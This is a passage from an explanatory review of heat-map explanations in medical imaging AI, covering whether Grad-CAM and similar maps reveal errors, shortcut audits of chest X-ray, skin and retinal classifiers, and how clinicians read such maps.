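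Photographs of the retina provide similar evidence. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) took networks pretrained on large image collections and adapted them to detect diabetic eye disease. The best reached an AUROC of 0.92 on photographs from a source outside the training data. On another set of photographs, the heat maps were compared with lesion outlines drawn by experts, and the average Dice score was about 0.13. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Since these lesions can be tiny, a coarse map would score poorly even if it were centred on one. A badly placed map is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is wrong.

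### A test at three sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a direct test of whether heat maps reveal errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong, so a good warning sign would have been useful.

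The hit rates mentioned earlier, 0.575 for the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps and 0.888 for radiologists, come from the Stanford X-rays, where the transformer's maps reached only 0.381. Hit rates also varied greatly between findings. The convolutional network's was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at NIH but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a big target in a predictable place, so a hit there is not very impressive.

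To include false alarms, Chapagai and colleagues needed a score that did not depend on a marked finding. They used software to outline the chest region, meaning the lungs and heart with a small margin, and measured how concentrated each map was on it:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, $E$ is 1. Before the analysis, they specified three hypotheses:

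1. Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
3. At a new hospital, concentration and confidence together detect errors better than confidence alone.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network, but only within individual findings. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less concentrated in others.

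For the second hypothesis, these are the AUROCs for telling correct flags from wrong ones. Confidence is how far the network's output was above the flagging threshold.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, map concentration | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, map concentration | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

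Map concentration was almost no help in telling right flags from wrong ones, except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there confidence was better. At every site, at least 97% of the convolutional network's flags had maps with $E$ of 1 or more, so almost all its maps passed this check, including those for wrong flags.

To test the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues used half of the NIH test patients to fit two formulas that predict whether a flag is correct. The first used the network's confidence and how much its output changed when they mirrored the image. The second also used map concentration. On the remaining decisions, the second formula's AUROC for flags was between 0.023 lower and 0.005 higher than the first's. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

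For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding map concentration to the formula made error detection significantly worse. At NIH, when two flags had similar confidence, the one with the more concentrated map was slightly more likely to be wrong, so the formula counted concentration against a flag. In Hanoi, correct flags tended to have more concentrated maps, so the formula adjusted in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps were also more informative in Hanoi than at NIH, which suggests that the change was not limited to Grad-CAM.

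The difference matters when using maps to filter flags. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half would have reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have reduced it to 50%. At NIH, selecting flags by their maps would have raised the share of wrong flags from 64% to 65%.

Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. At NIH, the median concentration was 1.94 for enlarged-heart flags but only 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. If a hospital's heart flags are usually right and its infiltration flags are usually wrong, correct flags will have more concentrated maps overall, even if concentration doesn't help in deciding whether a particular heart flag is right. At a hospital with the opposite pattern, correct flags will have less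 concentrated maps overall.

The results for individual findings support this explanation. For the convolutional network, concentration did better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while confidence did so in 14. For the transformer, concentration did better than chance in none of the 23 combinations, and confidence in 18.

Refitting the formulas with labelled cases from each site did not make maps useful for checking flags. It helped somewhat with findings the networks had missed, raising the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 for both networks at Stanford and for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Missed findings often had more concentrated maps than correct negatives, probably because the network had come close to flagging them.

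The study's main weakness is that concentration on the chest is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement. A map that highlights a healthy lung scores as well as one that highlights the diseased lung, whereas a radiologist might notice that the highlighted tissue is healthy. The study had no human readers, so radiologists might get more from the maps than the scores suggest. The NIH labels are also noisy because they were extracted from written reports, and some of the flags counted as wrong were probably correct. The Stanford and Hanoi results do not have this problem because panels of radiologists labelled those X-rays.

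Zhang and colleagues demonstrated that a map can stay the same while the prediction goes wrong. When that happens, even an excellent human reader can't detect the error from the map.

### Why a map is not a second opinion

In the class activation map worked out by hand earlier, the cells added up to the class score minus its bias, multiplied by the number of cells. This holds for every network of that design, including the convolutional one here. If each feature map has $N$ cells, adding up the whole map gives

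$$\sum_{u} M_c(u) = \sum_k w_{kc}\sum_u A_k(u) = N\sum_k w_{kc}\,\bar{A}_k = N\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The first step changes the order of addition. The second uses the fact that a feature map's total is $N$ times its average. The last follows from the definition of the class score.

Now suppose that, in the earlier example, the pattern behind the 4 appears at the bottom right of the image instead of the top left, and nothing else changes:

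$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps add up to 6, so the score minus the bias is 1.5 in both cases. If the top left is diseased lung and the bottom right is empty background, the first map looks sensible and the second looks absurd. But the network outputs the same probability for both images, because averaging the feature maps discards the positions.

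A doctor who reads "90% pneumonia", sees a strong response on the map and becomes more certain is counting the same evidence twice. The map can add only the location of the evidence. Chapagai and colleagues found that, among flags, the map's concentration was almost unrelated to confidence, so it was not just a restatement of the score, but it also had little to do with whether the flag was right. Their explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag.

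The equation is not exact for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values. But Grad-CAM uses the same feature maps and weights, so it has no independent source of information. The transformer has no such equation, but its maps were no better at revealing wrong flags.

### Training a network to produce sensible maps

Engineers can also train a network so that its maps match experts' markings. Faruqui and Dubey did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

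$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{H_{\text{in}}}{H}\right)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $H$ is the number of cells in the hottest half of the Grad-CAM map, and $H_{\text{in}}$ is the number of those cells inside the radiologists' boxes. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new penalty. If 20 of 50 hot cells are inside the boxes, the term in brackets is 0.6.

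Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, covering seven findings and various versions of the penalty. In their example of fluid around the lungs, the map from ordinary training spread over much of the image, while the map from training with the penalty focused on the boxes. Accuracy did not improve as the penalty grew stronger; the median stayed about the same and the mean fell slightly. A larger share of the attribution fell inside the boxes, but the maps also missed more of the boxes entirely.

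Without this kind of training, a map that highlights the disease is at least mild evidence that the network has found it, because the network was not trained to highlight that area. A network that was trained to do so may produce a well-placed map even when its prediction is wrong. The same caution applies to the mammogram network of Barnett and colleagues, which they trained to respond inside the areas that a radiologist had marked.

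*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) extends the objection to all measures of plausibility, because they rely on human knowledge that is independent of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because people want an explanation to help them understand a decision, not to persuade them that the decision is correct.

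Supporters of such training can reply that it improves the network as well as the map, because a network that has learned to ignore everything outside the lungs should be less likely to fail at a new hospital. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started with a similar assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, but came to doubt it.

They built two training sets, each with a deliberate flaw. One was for detecting an enlarged heart, and 90% of the patients with the condition came from one of two image collections. The other was for detecting pneumonia, and 90% of the patients with it had X-rays taken from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The test images had the opposite pattern, so a network that relied on the collection or the direction would do badly.

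The researchers then tried several ways to make the networks ignore irrelevant areas. For pneumonia, they defined the relevant area with radiologists' boxes, and for enlarged hearts, with a circle that left out the edges of the image. One approach trained the networks on copies of the images with the pixels outside the relevant area shuffled. Another, ActDiff, penalised differences between the network's internal activity on the original image and on the shuffled copy. A third, GradMask, penalised large gradients outside the relevant area, and is the closest of the three to Faruqui and Dubey's method. The overlap figures in the table are for integrated gradients.

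| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The AUROC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing because the ordinary network relied on the direction of the X-ray, which was now misleading. All three methods raised the AUROC on both tasks, so the supporters are right that expert markings can improve a network. But the methods that raised it most did not produce the best maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC most, even though its maps overlapped the boxes less than the ordinary network's did. For enlarged hearts, shuffled copies gave the highest AUROC but improved the maps least. Across all their networks for real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues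 found no evidence that networks with better maps performed better.

The benefits also depended on the flaw in the training data. Without it, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the pneumonia task, compared with 0.75 for GradMask and 0.60 for ActDiff.

Better maps did accompany better performance on artificial images, where the misleading feature was a small box in a corner. But real hospitals may differ in ways that affect the whole image, such as contrast, so a network could rely on a misleading feature inside the area experts marked and still produce a sensible map. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small data sets with large, deliberate differences between training and test images, so maps and performance might be more closely related in other settings. For now, engineers who train networks with expert markings need to measure accuracy at new hospitals to show that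 the markings help, because better-looking maps are not evidence that they do.

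## Can explanations reveal what a model has wrongly learned?

A heat map may help engineers find out why a model keeps making the same mistake, even if it cannot show that an individual prediction is wrong. Auditors search many cases for rules that a model has wrongly learned. Marzyeh Ghassemi, first author of *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, worries that explanations make doctors overconfident but wants developers to use them to audit and monitor models for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's write-up of a 2020 talk.

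*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits of this kind have repeatedly found non-obvious faults in highly accurate models. One real model detected pneumonia from hospital markers, much like the invented network with the metal marker.

### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, and an odd one is easy to dismiss as a fluke. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes software that partly automates the work by computing a heat map for every image of a class, such as "horse", and grouping similar maps. A person then judges whether each group reflects a sensible way to recognise a horse.

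The grouping uses a technique called spectral clustering. Take four maps, two with a hot corner and two with a hot centre, and let the similarity be 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. In the matrix below, each diagonal entry is the sum of one map's similarities to the others, and each remaining entry is minus the similarity of two maps:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

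Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of groups. Real maps are always somewhat similar to each other, so analysts look for a jump from small eigenvalues to large ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a well-known collection of 9,963 photographs. One classifier, which was not a neural network, recognised horses in four ways: by a horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by a source tag at the edge of an upright photograph, or by a source tag at the edge of a wide one. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

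They also found a fault in a neural network that they had missed when inspecting its heat maps by eye. The network needed square images, so software padded the edges of the photographs. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detection networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Their first data set combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second came from hospitals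 in one region of Spain.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the other data set. That drop alone showed that something was wrong. The heat maps suggested what the problem was, since they often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulder region.

The researchers tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed with the markers, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks relied on how patients were positioned.

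That last finding is the best evidence here that an audit can add something to accuracy tests. Both data sets had the difference in positioning, so it could have helped the networks at the "new" hospitals too. A test at another hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to use explanations as well as external validation before deployment.

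### Pictures that flip the prediction

To audit skin-cancer classifiers, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained image generators to make counterfactual images (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). They trained each generator to produce realistic images that stayed close to the original but moved one classifier's output across its threshold, and to avoid changes that don't affect the output.

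For every photograph, the generator produced a "benign" version and a "malignant" one. Comparing these two with each other, instead of with the original, helps avoid mistaking the generator's artifacts for features that the classifier uses. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

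The audit covered five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, and thousands of counterfactual images. All five relied on how dark the lesion was, usually in the same direction as dermatologists do. But they also responded to features that dermatologists don't normally use, such as hair and the texture of the surrounding skin. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted in 42% of pairs that the background differed in pinkness.

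To test the effect of the pink tint, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs without using a generator. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's outputs towards benign and one app's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. Different lighting or camera settings could therefore change a diagnosis.

The method can miss differences between images, because the dermatologists could report only those they noticed and could describe. A generator may also change several features at once. The malignant versions often had darker background skin, for example, but the audit could not establish whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be worrying for patients with dark skin.

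### Shortcuts without a location

A heat map would probably have missed the pink tint, because it covers the whole photograph. Suppose a network's score is simply the average brightness of an image with $N$ pixels. The slope for every pixel is then the same:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N}$$

A gradient map of this network is a uniform colour, with no region that stands out for investigation. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns each pixel $x_i/N$, so the map is a faint copy of the image. On an X-ray, it would highlight the bones and heart.

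The map from a network that responds to contrast can be just as misleading. If the score is the variance of the $N$ pixels around their average $\bar{x}$, the slope for pixel $x_i$ is $2(x_i - \bar{x})/N$, which is largest in magnitude in the brightest and darkest parts of the image. A network that responds to sharpness depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, so its map would tend to trace the outlines of ribs and organs. A radiologist could easily mistake either map for evidence that the network had learned some anatomy.

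Engineers can look for such shortcuts in the data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates the positive X-rays in a data set from the negative ones. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can detect only shortcuts based on properties that someone has thought to test.

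### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the COVID-19 audit had good reason to expect shortcuts before they saw a heat map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

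When the image contained a tag, heat maps of the faulty networks highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the plain gradient map and an ideal map of the tag alone was 0.65 for faulty networks and 0.56 for sound networks, which ignored the tag. Identical maps would score 1. On the dog photographs, the sound networks' maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty networks' maps (0.76 against 0.71), so a highlighted tag does not by itself prove a fault.

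The blurred background was harder to find. Although it was confined to one part of the image, no method reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. When the images contained no shortcut, the explanations did not clearly show that a network would respond to one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. The median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

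| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they were warned. The table shows that people who saw heat maps rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one even without a warning. But their rating of 3 means they were undecided, which would not be enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

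*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with that verdict, since nobody had suspected the tag on the horse photographs. However, their software analysed a whole collection in which many images contained the tag, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' hardest test used only images without the shortcut. An audit is therefore much more likely to find a shortcut if it covers every class and includes the training images, where any shortcut must be present.

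### Audits of foundation models

Many newer systems build on foundation models, which developers train on huge general datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. These models learn shortcuts too. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites evidence that foundation models for tissue slides encode differences between scanners and laboratories, which severely reduces diagnostic accuracy. In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues found signs that pretrained models are sensitive to the scale and position of the retina in a photograph.

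Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, audited models that take both images and text. Their method extends TCAV to about 20,000 words. A second model scores how well each word fits each image, and a linear fit then finds the direction $v_k$ in the audited model's internal activity that corresponds to word $k$. The importance of the word is the average slope of the "malignant" score $S$ in that direction, over $N$ images with activity $a_i$:

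$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

For skin lesions, "tattoo" ranked high. The images that best matched it showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When Janizek and colleagues drew dots resembling this ink on pictures of plain skin, the model's predicted probability of cancer rose. After they added worked examples to the prompt, this effect persisted for dark skin but disappeared for light skin, so the findings of an audit with one prompt may not hold for another. A second model predicted lower probabilities of cancer when the background was a face, neck or scalp.

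The method did poorly on concepts of position, such as left and right, which heat maps handle well. It also needs access to a model's internals, so Janizek and colleagues audited small open models instead of commercial ones.

AI agents can now take over some of the experts' work. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes agents that examine features learned from chest X-rays and sort them into likely shortcuts, genuine evidence of a pneumothorax and ordinary anatomy. Their instructions give examples of each category, such as text and medical devices for shortcuts and the edge of a collapsed lung for genuine evidence. A real sign that medicine has not yet described would not be among these examples, and an agent could easily misclassify it.

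### A shortcut or an undiscovered sign?

Experts face the same difficulty when a map highlights something unexpected. The highlighted feature may be a shortcut, a suppressor like the empty corner of the X-ray, or a real sign that nobody knew about. The best-studied example is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reached an AUROC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas.

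To explain how a network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, some ophthalmologists suggested differences in anatomy, and others, less seriously, suggested traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network that identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They then used occlusion, which covers parts of an image, to see which parts affected its predictions. In 80% of 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, had a strong effect. This led them to measure the vessels there, and they found that the angles between them differed between men and women. But when they taught people to use these angles in an online quiz, the average score was only 54%.

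If a model also works at other hospitals, it is more likely to have learned a real sign, but this does not prove it, since the COVID-19 audit found shortcuts that also work across hospitals. Evidence from a different kind of image is more persuasive. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.80 with retinal photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina. Mascara is unlikely to explain these results.

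The deciding test is to define a measurement for the highlighted area and take it in new patients whose images were all taken in the same way. If the difference remains, it belongs to the patients, and if it disappears, it came from how the images were collected. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues did much of this for the retina in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023). They used only healthy eyes, so diseases more common in one sex could not explain the result. Heat maps and generated images suggested 14 measurements, and 9 of these differed between men and women in a first set of 100 photographs. The researchers then retested the 9 on 400 other photographs. They corrected for multiple tests, because about one in 20 measurements with no real difference will look significant by chance.

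Several differences were confirmed. For example, men's retinal vessels had on average 0.3 standard deviations more branching points than women's. If the values are normally distributed, a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. The network ranked about 78% of such pairs correctly on other photographs from the same hospital (AUROC 0.785), so it must have used more than this difference.

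These measurements show that the differences are real, but not that the network uses them. To test whether it does, engineers have to change only the vessels in a photograph and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. A property that changes the output is a sign worth studying if it still predicts the diagnosis once all patients are imaged in the same way, and a shortcut if it does not.

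Even then, experts may disagree about what the sign means. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a panel of technical, medical and social-science experts who reviewed the visual features behind several classifiers' outputs. Together they identified associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

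## How experts should read an explanation image

The meaning of a heat map depends on several settings that the screen may not show.

### What to find out before looking at the map

A heat map explains one output. The chest X-ray network that scores 14 findings can have 14 different Grad-CAM maps for a single image, and the map for "enlarged heart" does not help an expert judge a flag for pneumonia. Software can also draw a map with just as much red for a finding that the network rejected. A map of the class score can also differ from a map of the probability. If the probabilities of all classes must add up to 100%, a region can raise the probability of "malignant" merely by lowering the score for "benign", and a map of the "malignant" score would leave that region blank.

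Many methods explain the difference between the image and something else, and the choice of comparison can turn evidence for a finding into evidence against it. Suppose a network detects air around a lung by how dark a certain region is, so the region's brightness has a weight of −1. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this patient's region has a brightness of 0.1. For a simple weighted sum, integrated gradients multiplies the weight by the difference from the baseline:

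$$\text{black baseline: } -1\times(0.1-0)=-0.1 \qquad \text{grey baseline: } -1\times(0.1-0.5)=+0.4$$

The dark region counts slightly against the finding with a black baseline but clearly in favour of it with a mid-grey one, even though the image and the network are the same.

The common methods differ both in what they compare and in what a strong colour means:

| Map | What a strong colour means | Compared with |
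|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A tiny change here would move the score, up or down | The same image, minimally changed |
| Grad-CAM | Features here raise the class score; evidence against it stays blank | No other image |
| Integrated gradients | This pixel accounts for part of the difference, for or against | A baseline image, often black |
| Occlusion | Covering this region changes the output | The same image with the region covered |
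| SHAP | Knowing this region raises or lowers the expected output | The average prediction |
| Attention map | The network drew heavily on this region, for or against | The other regions |

Some viewing software also ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative and colours it only by size, so strong evidence against a finding looks like strong evidence for it.

The colours in an explanation image have no fixed meaning, so someone used to one display could read another backwards. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) used blue for low attention and red for high. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed surgeons a heat map on which dark blue marked the most important regions.

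### Scale, grid and slices

Viewers usually rescale each map to its own maximum, as in the example worked by hand earlier. Give that small network a bias of −1. One patient's map has the cells 4, 0, 1 and 1, and another patient's cells are a tenth as large:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{and}\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

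The cells average 1.5 for the first patient and 0.15 for the second, so the class scores are 0.5 and −0.85, and the probabilities are 62% and 30%. At a 50% threshold, the software flags only the first patient, yet the two overlays are identical.

Rescaling can also hide a cell's contribution to the score. If a metal marker adds a cell with a value of 20, the cell with a value of 4 drops to 0.2 and turns blue, though it contributes as much as before. Viewing software that shows every patient's map on one fixed scale, with the scale printed next to the map, would avoid both problems.

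A map's grid limits how precisely it can locate anything. If an X-ray covers 40 cm of the patient and its map has 10 by 10 cells, each cell is 4 cm wide. A nodule 1 cm across fills about a twentieth of a cell, and two nodules in neighbouring cells merge into one patch. Readers therefore can't take the edge of a patch as the border of a lesion. *PulmoX-Net* (2026), which introduces a network for chest X-rays, warns readers to treat Grad-CAM as coarse localisation and not as an outline of the disease.

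For CT and MRI scans, the explanation image also depends on how the software combines the slices. Müller-Franzes and colleagues built a transformer that gives a weight to every slice and to every patch within a slice, with each set of weights adding up to 1. Their software multiplies the two weights and interpolates the result. Suppose slice 12 has a weight of 0.6 and its strongest patch 0.2, while slice 20 has a weight of 0.05 and its strongest patch 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.04, so the patch in slice 12 is three times as strong. A display that ignored the slice weights would make the patch in slice 20 look four times as strong. The weights also add up to 1 when there is no lesion, so the total attention is the same in a healthy scan as in one with a tumour.

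A radiologist rated 150 of these attention maps and 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network, without knowing which network each map came from. The scans were breast MRIs, chest CTs and knee MRIs. The attention maps highlighted the right slice in 136 cases and the core of the lesion in 57, compared with 37 and none for the Grad-CAM maps. On the knee scans, the attention maps highlighted the right slice in 47 of 50 cases but the torn cartilage in only 3. A reader could sensibly use such a map to choose a slice, but not to locate the tear. These results don't show that attention maps are better in general, because only one radiologist rated them and the networks differed as well as the maps.

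### What a map leaves open

Even a reader who knows all these settings cannot infer the following from a heat map:

- Why the region mattered. The network may have responded to its brightness, its texture, an edge or an object lying on top of it.
- Whether the finding is there. The software draws a map for a false alarm in the same way as for a correct flag.
- How severe the disease is. The depth of the red depends on the rescaling and the size of the patch depends on the grid. A network that learned only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" had no reason to grade the disease anyway.
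- That the unlit regions are normal. A pneumonia map has no reason to highlight a broken rib. An occlusion map can even leave pneumonia in both lungs unlit, if either lung alone is enough for a high score.

### The interpretability gap

Ghassemi and colleagues call the first of these problems the interpretability gap. The map shows which part of the image mattered to the model's output, but the reader has to supply the reason it mattered.

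*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a network that classifies a skin lesion as melanoma, with a map that marks the lesion's lower left part. A dermatologist who finds a known sign of melanoma there will assume that the network used it, although the map shows only where the network responded. If there is no known sign there, the dermatologist doesn't know what the network responded to. If a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark lies in the same area as a real sign, the dermatologist can't tell which of them mattered. The paper connects this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

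Users notice that heat maps don't give reasons. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of heat map in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*. Most participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but they wanted more accurate maps and more detail about why the AI had picked out the region.

The gap can lead two competent people to opposite conclusions. Suppose a breathless 70-year-old man has a bedside X-ray. The network outputs a 78% probability of pneumonia, and the Grad-CAM map has a single red patch over the lower right lung. The patch covers both a faint haze and a sticker that holds a heart-monitor lead.

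Reader A had already noticed the haze. A concludes that the network detected it too, becomes more certain and prescribes antibiotics. Reader B notices the sticker and knows that monitored patients tend to be sicker, so a network could learn to use the sticker as a shortcut. B concludes that the network did not use the lung, disregards the 78% and starts looking for heart failure.

If the haze and the sticker lie in the same 4 cm cell, the map looks the same whichever of them the network used, so it doesn't favour either reader's account. An engineer could erase the sticker and run the image again. An output still near 78% would count against B's account, and a fall to 30% would count against A's. The test still wouldn't show what is wrong with the patient, because a network that relies on stickers will sometimes be right. To find that out, the readers need an older X-ray, an ultrasound scan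 or a blood test.

The sticker example is invented, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a guide for radiologists, mentions a real counterpart. Some networks that detect air around a lung rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A map can highlight the correct side of the chest simply because the drain is there.

### How well experts understand these images

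Most studies measure whether clinicians find an explanation clear, but people can find an explanation clear and still misread it. Ud Din and colleagues found 33 medical imaging studies that measured understanding directly, 25 of which reported a positive effect. The 33 studies typically used clarity ratings, though some set interpretation tasks.

In *Translating the machine* (2025), a study of AI analyses of eye scans, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues interviewed 27 clinicians: ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians' comprehension varied significantly across six types of output, and they seem to have often overestimated it.

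Wysocki and colleagues also report that explanations increased clinicians' trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians rightly trusted it less, while less experienced clinicians' responses were mixed. So the clinicians who most need help spotting a bad output may get the least from an explanation. The clinicians broadly agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

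Adding detail to an explanation does not reliably make it easier to understand. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians saw a confidence score, then a map of the tumour's location, then a more detailed map with confidence levels. The clinicians rated the explanations harder to understand as the detail increased.

*Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of map for prostate MRI on ten radiologists with an average of 12 years' experience. On a usefulness scale of 1 to 5, SHAP scored only 2.0, but Grad-CAM scored 3.1 and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference image, scored 3.4. With ten raters, the margins of error are wide. Ud Din and colleagues summarise the study as showing that radiologists found the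 maps difficult to interpret, which leaves out the variation between methods.

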